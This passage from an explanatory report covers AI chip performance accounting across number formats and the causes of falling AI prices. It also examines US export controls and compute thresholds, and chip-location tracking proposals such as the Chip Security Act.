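| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The choice of format can reverse a comparison between companies. Three million Ironwoods are equivalent to 7 million H100s in any of these formats. A million Rubins are equivalent to 4 million H100s at 16 bits, 8.8 million at 8 bits and 17.7 million at 4 bits, so the company with the Rubins is behind at 16 bits but ahead at 8 or 4 bits. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of Rubins could report a fourfold increase at 16 bits or a nearly ninefold increase at 8 bits.

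Forecasters' totals need the same scrutiny. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity, counted in H100-equivalents, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. Shipments rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 20% more powerful in three months. That increase reflects a change in which TPUs Broadcom shipped and is weak evidence of long-run progress.

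Comparing growth in computing power with growth in electrical power helps to show how much comes from better chips and how much from more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Efficiency therefore improved by about a third each year, and the rest of the growth came from added capacity. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year, so performance per watt and per dollar rose by about 25% a year.

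Operations per second are a poor guide to inference performance in any number format. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and uses the GB300 instead of the H100 as its unit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If this difference persisted, a forecast based on 8-bit computing power would, after a few years, greatly underestimate how many agents the world could run.

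### How much hardware explains of the falling price of AI

The price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months.

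They call this six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. If that means compute takes six times as long to become 13 times cheaper, its price falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year, consistent with the 49% growth in performance per dollar. The table shows the remainder that would be due to other causes.

| | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of a given score | 13× | 2,200× |
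| Performance per dollar at 49% a year | 1.5× | 3.3× |
| The same, plus a single move from 16 bits to 4 | 6× | 13× |
| Left for other causes after both | 2.2× | 170× |

In proportional terms, moving from 16 bits to 4 could account for just over half of a single year's fall, but a provider can do this only once. Over three years, hardware and number formats together explain about a third of the fall, and hardware alone about 16%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that providers pass the whole fourfold increase in speed on to customers as lower prices.

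Better models explain more of the fall in AI prices than cheaper hardware does. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the causes, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. That broad category includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It may also include some of the benefit of quantisation, if the hardware prices they used don't reflect narrower formats.

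Profit margins also affect prices, particularly for new abilities. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

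Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI points out that distilled models do disproportionately well on them and seem more brittle in general. It also expects that models below some minimum size can't be capable agents, however well they are distilled. This limit would slow the fall in prices.

Buyers may not see such large savings. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index built from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted for model quality. Prices in the index roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than 13-fold. The difference may partly arise because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu's estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those that models may have seen in training changed the estimated rate by two-thirds. The price per completed task stopped falling because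 reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

### Whether cheaper computation raises demand for chips

When something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Economists call this a rebound effect. If the price of computation halves because each chip does twice as much, companies need 25% fewer chips if use grows by 50%, but 50% more if use triples.

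Current evidence fits the second case. Agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data from the model marketplace OpenRouter that Koparkar cites. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of ability became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI also reported that by mid-2026 the largest cloud companies' capital spending was four times its level when GPT-4 was released in 2023.

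None of this proves that lower prices caused the growth. Models became more capable over the same years, and people would probably have paid for more computation even at constant prices. Much of the spending went on training and on expected future demand. To isolate the rebound, researchers would need to measure how use responds when the price of the same model changes. Zhu found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, which suggests that such changes have been small.

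For the next few years, the shortage of chips may matter more than the size of the rebound. Demand for tokens appears to be outgrowing the capacity to produce them, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). While that continues, companies will buy every chip they can get and use more efficient formats to serve more requests without cutting their orders. If format gains end at 4 bits, the same chips will produce fewer tokens than past trends imply, and the shortage could last longer. Efficiency would reduce orders for chips only after supply had caught up, and only if use then grew more slowly than the price of computation fell.

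## How export rules and compute thresholds count low-precision operations

US rules limit which AI chips companies can export to China, while laws in the EU, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. The export rules multiply a chip's speed by the bit width of the numbers it processes, so two 8-bit operations count as much as one 16-bit operation. The training laws count every operation equally, regardless of bit width.

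### The export formula

The legal formula for total processing performance (TPP) appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each multiply-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The notes to the formula settle four further points:

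- The bit length is that of the wider input, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations counts as an 8-bit operation.
- If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts.
- Only dense speeds count, not the higher figures for sparse matrices.
- The scores of all the processing units on a chip add up.

In this table, each speed is in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
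|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 × 16 = 20,800 | 2,600 × 8 = 20,800 | – | 20,800 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 × 16 = 10,736 | 2,517 × 8 = 20,136 | 2,517 × 4 = 10,068 | 20,136 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 | 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 140,000 |

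The H200 and MI325X get the same score in either format because halving the bit width exactly doubles their speed. Rubin's speed more than quadruples from 16 bits to 8, so its score more than doubles. Its score at 4 bits is the same as at 8. Scores also depend on whether sparse speeds count. Trainium3's sparse 16-bit speed would give it a score of 40,272, twice its score under the rule.

US regulators have changed how they count low-precision operations before. An older formula for rating computers took these operations into account, but the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that officials found it did not adequately separate cheap commodity machines from specialised high-performance ones. The replacement formula counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, which suits physics simulations but would leave out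 most of what an AI chip can do.

### From fast links to performance density

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, and later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800. Slower links make it harder to train one model across many chips, but software can partly compensate. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

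In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition about links between chips, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without the density limit, a company could replace one chip that has a TPP of 4,800 with three small ones that have a TPP of 1,600 each.

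| TPP | Performance density | What a data-centre chip needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | licence or advance notification |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | licence or advance notification |

A designer can lower a chip's density by making it bigger, but this is expensive, and current chipmaking equipment cannot print a single die larger than about 860 square millimetres. A chip that scores 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres to avoid all four rows, so the practical ceiling for a data-centre chip made from one die was just under 2,400.

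### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. With that score and density, it fell outside every row of the table. The 2023 limits did not cover memory, and the H20's memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's 3.35.

The next table shows how much this matters for the 16-bit, 8-billion-parameter model used in earlier sections. Each user's KV cache takes 0.2 gigabytes, and both chips run at their peak rates.

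| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One new token for one user | 4.8 ms | 4.1 ms |
| One new token for each of 300 users | 23 ms | 32 ms |
| A prompt of 2,000 tokens | 32 ms | 216 ms |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it generates text faster for one user and takes only about 40% longer with 300 users. Without caches to read, it would be almost seven times slower than the H100 with 300 users, because arithmetic would be the bottleneck on the H20 but only barely on the H100. The H20 is therefore suited to long conversations but not to long prompts or training. Reasoning models and agents generate a lot of text, so limiting only arithmetic became less effective as companies used them more.

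In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. The government agreed to allow sales again that summer.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published limits while relaxing the policy as a whole. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences to send restricted chips to China. They now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits, and the MI325X, with about 6,000, is just within them. GB300 and Rubin exceed both.

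The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The total TPP of each product exported to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have bought for use in the United States.

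*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates how many chips the export rule allows China to buy. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and CNAS assumes that 85% went to American customers, so China could buy half as many as they did, or 850,000. Including the MI325X, the total is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, compared with an estimated 390,000 that Chinese factories would make in 2026. If officials approved every kind of chip within the limits, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expects approvals only for the H200 and MI325X, because a 25% tariff announced the day after the rule applies only to them.

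CNAS converted its estimates of Chinese chip production into H200 equivalents using TPP, which leaves out memory. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H200, but together they have 5.6 times its memory bandwidth. Two countries whose chips have the same total TPP could therefore differ greatly in how much text those chips can generate.

The new bandwidth limit closes part of this gap. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, describes both limits as proxies for the ability to train advanced AI. Bandwidth matters at least as much for running models as for training them. But the limit covers only DRAM, the separate memory chips beside the processor, and not SRAM, the memory on the processor itself. Chips that run language models from SRAM, such as Groq's, can read their memory very quickly and still have little or no DRAM bandwidth under this definition. These chips would still have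 to meet the TPP limit and the other conditions.

CNAS also points out that the limits do not bind the government, which can change the rule or approve faster chips whenever it likes.

### Gaming cards and laptops

The 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their performance density, if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Gaming chips above 4,800 could still go to China if the exporter notified the government first. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, the exemption was meant to permit exports of chips for consumer uses.

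Nvidia advertises its RTX 5090 graphics card at 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is the sparse FP4 figure. The dense speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by the 4-bit length gives a TPP of 6,704. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, advertised at 2,375 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,750. It has the same 32 gigabytes of memory and the same bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, so the upper limit for one user running a 32-billion-parameter model in 4 bits is 104 tokens per second on both cards. Nvidia later released a second version for China with 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, which lowers that limit to 78.

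The distinction between consumer and data-centre chips depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets them, not on how buyers use them. A company can put gaming cards in a server, although the cards lack the fast links that large training runs need.

Laptop chips are far below these limits. The NPU in the Snapdragon X Elite performs 45 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 360, about 1/44 of the H200's. Such chips come under a much lighter entry in the same regulations. That entry lists anti-terrorism as its only reason for control, starts at 8 trillion operations per second, and does not adjust for bit width.

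### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. But to buy the chips, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China have needed a licence since November 2023, even for their offices outside China, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

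A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts renting out chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share work as one system. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them out above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

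The table shows the largest number of chips that stays within 12 million TPP, along with their combined speed and bandwidth. Speeds are in quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second, and bandwidth is in petabytes per second.

| Chip | Number | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 757 | 0.75 | 1.5 | – | 3.6 |
| GB300 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
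| Rubin | 85 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

A Chinese developer that trains in 16 bits should therefore prefer older chips, which do more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as Rubin for the same TPP. Newer chips are better for 4-bit work. Either way, the threshold allows substantial training. 757 H200s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform the operations in DeepSeek-V4's main training run in about six months.

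The threshold may be easier to work around for running models than for training them. A rack of 72 Rubins has a TPP of about 10 million, just within the limit. Going by Morrison Foerster's description, a company could apparently rent one such rack in each of several unconnected data centres. Training a single model that way would be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but separate racks can answer different users' requests without being connected.

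The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the size of the threshold and the way it adds up data centres.

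### Thresholds on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations.

None of these laws adjusts for precision. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation without mentioning bit width, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers give two ways to estimate total training compute. One is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved (its utilisation). Precision affects the second method only through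 the peak speed, which must be the figure for the format the developer used. A developer who entered Rubin's 16-bit speed for a 4-bit run, with the same utilisation figure, would underestimate the total almost ninefold.

The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU threshold is stated only in floating-point operations. A developer who trained in INT8 might therefore argue that most of the training operations did not count toward the EU threshold. This argument would be weak for block-scaled integers, because the AI Act describes floating-point numbers as integers scaled by a power of a fixed base. An MXINT8 number fits that description because it is an integer multiplied by a shared power of two.

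Small choices in counting can decide whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. By the rule of thumb, the main training run of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues list a figure 13% higher than the rule of thumb gives. The same percentage correction would put DeepSeek-V4 at 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold even before counting any later training.

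### Should the count depend on precision?

Suppose a developer has enough chips and time for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16. With the 1.47-fold speed-up from Nvidia's NVFP4 software, the same chips and time would allow 11.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 4 bits, but the higher loss from 4-bit training would reduce the real gain to roughly 1.15-fold. The table compares three ways of counting the operations in each run, treating all those in the NVFP4 run as 4-bit.

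| Way of counting | 16-bit run | 4-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation equally, as in current laws | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 11.8 × 10²⁴ |
| In proportion to bit width, as in TPP | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| By the quality of the resulting model | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | about 9.2 × 10²⁴ |

Equal counting puts the 4-bit run over the EU threshold, although the model is only about as good as one from a 16-bit run below it, which is a reason to adjust the count. But counting in proportion to bit width would undercount the 4-bit run by much more than equal counting overcounts it. It would also give developers a reason to switch formats, because they could perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 4 bits, roughly equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ in 16 bits, without exceeding a threshold of 10²⁵.

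A regulator could instead weight each format by the quality of the models it produces, but estimates vary too much to write into law. A model trained in 4 bits keeps from about 20% to 70% of its effective parameters, depending on the method. Regulators would also have to revise the weights constantly as training methods improved, and they would need to know which layers ran in which format. Counting all formats equally is simpler, and in this example its error is under 30%.

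Adjusting for bit width makes more sense for chips, because an export official has to set a limit before knowing how the buyer will use the chip. If the rules counted all operations equally, adding 4-bit circuits to the H200 could double its score without making it any better at 16-bit work. But TPP gives too little weight to 4-bit speed when buyers can use it. Publishing separate limits for each format would address this but make the rule more complicated.

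### For and against thresholds

A chip's TPP and bandwidth are on its datasheet, so an exporter can apply the limits without testing any models, and a laboratory can check the figures. Similarly, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Few companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold also spares small developers from the law's main duties. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and developers can influence them by training for particular tests.

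The main objection to compute thresholds is that a fixed number becomes outdated. If algorithmic progress improves efficiency threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²⁵ in two years. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed for small models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to distil, a thousandth of the EU threshold, and even the original 12-billion-parameter model took only about 1.4 × 10²⁴. Training compute also leaves out how long a model reasons in use, which can greatly affect its abilities.

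The European Commission can change its compute threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California requires a state agency to review the definitions in its law every year. These powers make compute thresholds more useful for deciding which models to examine more closely than for deciding which are safe.

Manufacturers also weaken chip limits by designing products to fit just below them. The A800 had slower links, the H20 had slower arithmetic and the RTX 5090 D scored 50 points below the limit. Each still provided most of what some buyers wanted. The limits still have some effect, since an H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to process a long prompt, but each limit mainly restricts the kinds of work that depend on whatever it measures.

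## Tracking chips when capable models run on small devices

Export limits keep chips out of a country only if buyers don't pass them on. By December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring technical checks on where exported AI chips end up. Such checks can be used to track chips in data centres, but capable models now also run on gaming cards and laptops, which are far harder to track.

### Why regulators start with chips

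The chips used to train AI models are easier to track than the models' weights, because anyone can copy weights but few companies can make the chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a handful of others design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, so a few companies' records cover most of the supply. Officials can also count chips, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Rubins would draw about 230 megawatts before cooling, which requires conspicuous electrical equipment.

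A tracking scheme can start with a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. Owners report when they sell, move or scrap a chip. Because some may report falsely, inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips there with the registry. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. The table shows the chance that a sample from a hypothetical registry of 100,000 chips in one country includes at least one missing chip.

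| Chips missing | Sample of 50 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 26% |

Even a small sample is likely to reveal a large diversion, provided the inspectors can see any chip they choose, which isn't guaranteed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's account of why Nvidia, which he runs, stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

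### How signal delay limits distance

Location verification checks a chip remotely by measuring how long it takes to reply to a message, or ping:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time the exchange took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

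maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. In optical fibre, light travels about a third more slowly, which reduces the distance to about 100 kilometres.

| Round-trip time | Limit in a vacuum | Limit in optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
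| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip on Hainan would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, even if the signals travelled in a straight line at the speed of light. A chip across the strait in Malaysia might respond in 2 milliseconds, which would prove that it was within 300 kilometres of the server and therefore not in China.

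Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the real distance is usually much shorter than the limit. If a busy network made the Malaysian chip take 20 milliseconds to reply, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres, which includes part of southern China. The measurement could not rule out that the chip had moved there, but it would not prove that it had. Adding servers helps, because the chip has to be within the limit for every one of them. Near a border, servers also have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only for chips that replied in under a millisecond.

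The checks also have to work even when owners have a strong motive to give false locations, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out. Developers have at least demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified pings and physical inspections as the two best ways to verify a chip's location. Pings did better in their cost-benefit analysis, but the researchers concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. The methods complement each other because a ping costs very little once the software exists, while an inspector can investigate chips that respond slowly or not at all.

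### How many chips reach China illegally

Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million reached China in total, with a median of 660,000. For comparison, CNAS estimated that the January 2026 export rule would let China legally buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

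Epoch AI describes 300,000 as roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or produced itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. This range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how well the export controls are working, which is a reason for better tracking.

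### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to check whether they have gone to a prohibited destination. Besides pings, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, and other methods the Commerce Secretary may choose.

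The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow and that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. The second objection matters because the percentages in the inspection table hold only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will check.

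In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding chip security to the annual defence bill, starting with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, Senate negotiators were also planning to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) in The Business Times reported that the House's final version included the Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

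Supporters argue that officials can't enforce the current rules without better information. The Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CNAS (2026) adds that chips are scarce, so each one diverted to an unauthorised user is unavailable to American companies and their allies.

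The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the bill. In March it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also argues that unproven security features could make foreign buyers trust American chips less, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June news report. But the industry is divided. The same report describes a letter supporting the bill from several companies, including GeoComply, which sells location checks and could gain business if it passes.

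Nvidia's own actions have weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses communication delays, among other data, to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). This is still a small share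 of Nvidia's chips, since the company has sold about 2 million H200s alone.

Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He also stressed the complexity of the supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to other companies that assemble the computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The drawback of relying on Nvidia's software is that the government would depend on information from a company whose compliance it is investigating.

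The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and could not access information about which models or data the chip was processing. That answers the concern about spying, but any added software can contain flaws. Publishing the code and letting outsiders test it would reduce this risk.

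### What location checks miss

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates three things an export official may want to verify: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Pings verify only location. They are acceptable on privacy grounds because they reveal nothing about the model, but this also means they cannot detect misuse, such as someone using a chip at its licensed location to run a model for fraud.

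Extending the checks to phones and laptops would be impractical. Their chips are far below the export limits, and the March text of the Chip Security Act covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Manufacturers will ship about 1.35 billion phones and PCs in 2026. If one in a thousand failed to answer a ping, officials would have 1.35 million cases to investigate, compared with 1,000 for a fleet of a million data-centre chips. Tracking phones would also reveal people's movements, while the location of a data-centre chip reveals little more than a company's address. Officials still couldn't tell from a phone's location which model it was running.

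At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it is easy to move on a cheap memory stick. In *Local AI Governance* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that neither of the usual forms of protection covers such models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, look for misuse and close accounts, but someone who runs the weights at home controls all the software around them. Laws also tend to be written for models provided by a company that can answer for their use, while local use may leave no record that a regulator can see. The same independence gives users privacy and autonomy, so Sokhansanj does not conclude that local AI is bad.

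*Small models, big threats* (2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, examines whether consumer hardware is powerful enough for several kinds of digital harm, including disinformation and fraud. Its simulations suggest that the hardware is sufficient in nearly all the cases studied, and the paper argues that protections aimed only at models with high computing needs leave a serious gap. This is evidence that a shortage of computing power won't prevent such harms, but much weaker evidence of how much harm will occur, which also depends on people's intentions and on how well banks, online platforms and the police respond.

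### Wider access and a higher frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency has two effects at once. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model with the same budget, including the companies with the largest budgets. This second effect is a reason to keep tracking chips, since it helps the largest developers improve as others catch up.

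Suppose a model costs $100 million to train in 2026. The estimates in earlier sections suggest that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar. At those rates, a dollar would buy about 4.5 times as much effective training each year as the year before, so training an equally capable model would cost about $22 million in 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
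|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the 2026 model | $100 million | $22 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| What $100 million of training would have cost in 2026 | $100 million | $450 million | $2 billion | $9 billion |

By 2029, a small company could afford to match the 2026 model, but a developer that still spent $100 million would have a much better one. The largest developers are therefore likely to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these developers have a particular responsibility to test their models and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for the abilities to spread.

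How much protection the largest models' lead over small ones provides depends on the kind of harm. In computer security the lead is valuable, because defenders with the best models can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But if a certain level of ability is enough to cause some harm, a small model that reaches it remains dangerous however far ahead the largest models are, unless defenders have used their lead to protect the likely targets.

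### How much control chips still give

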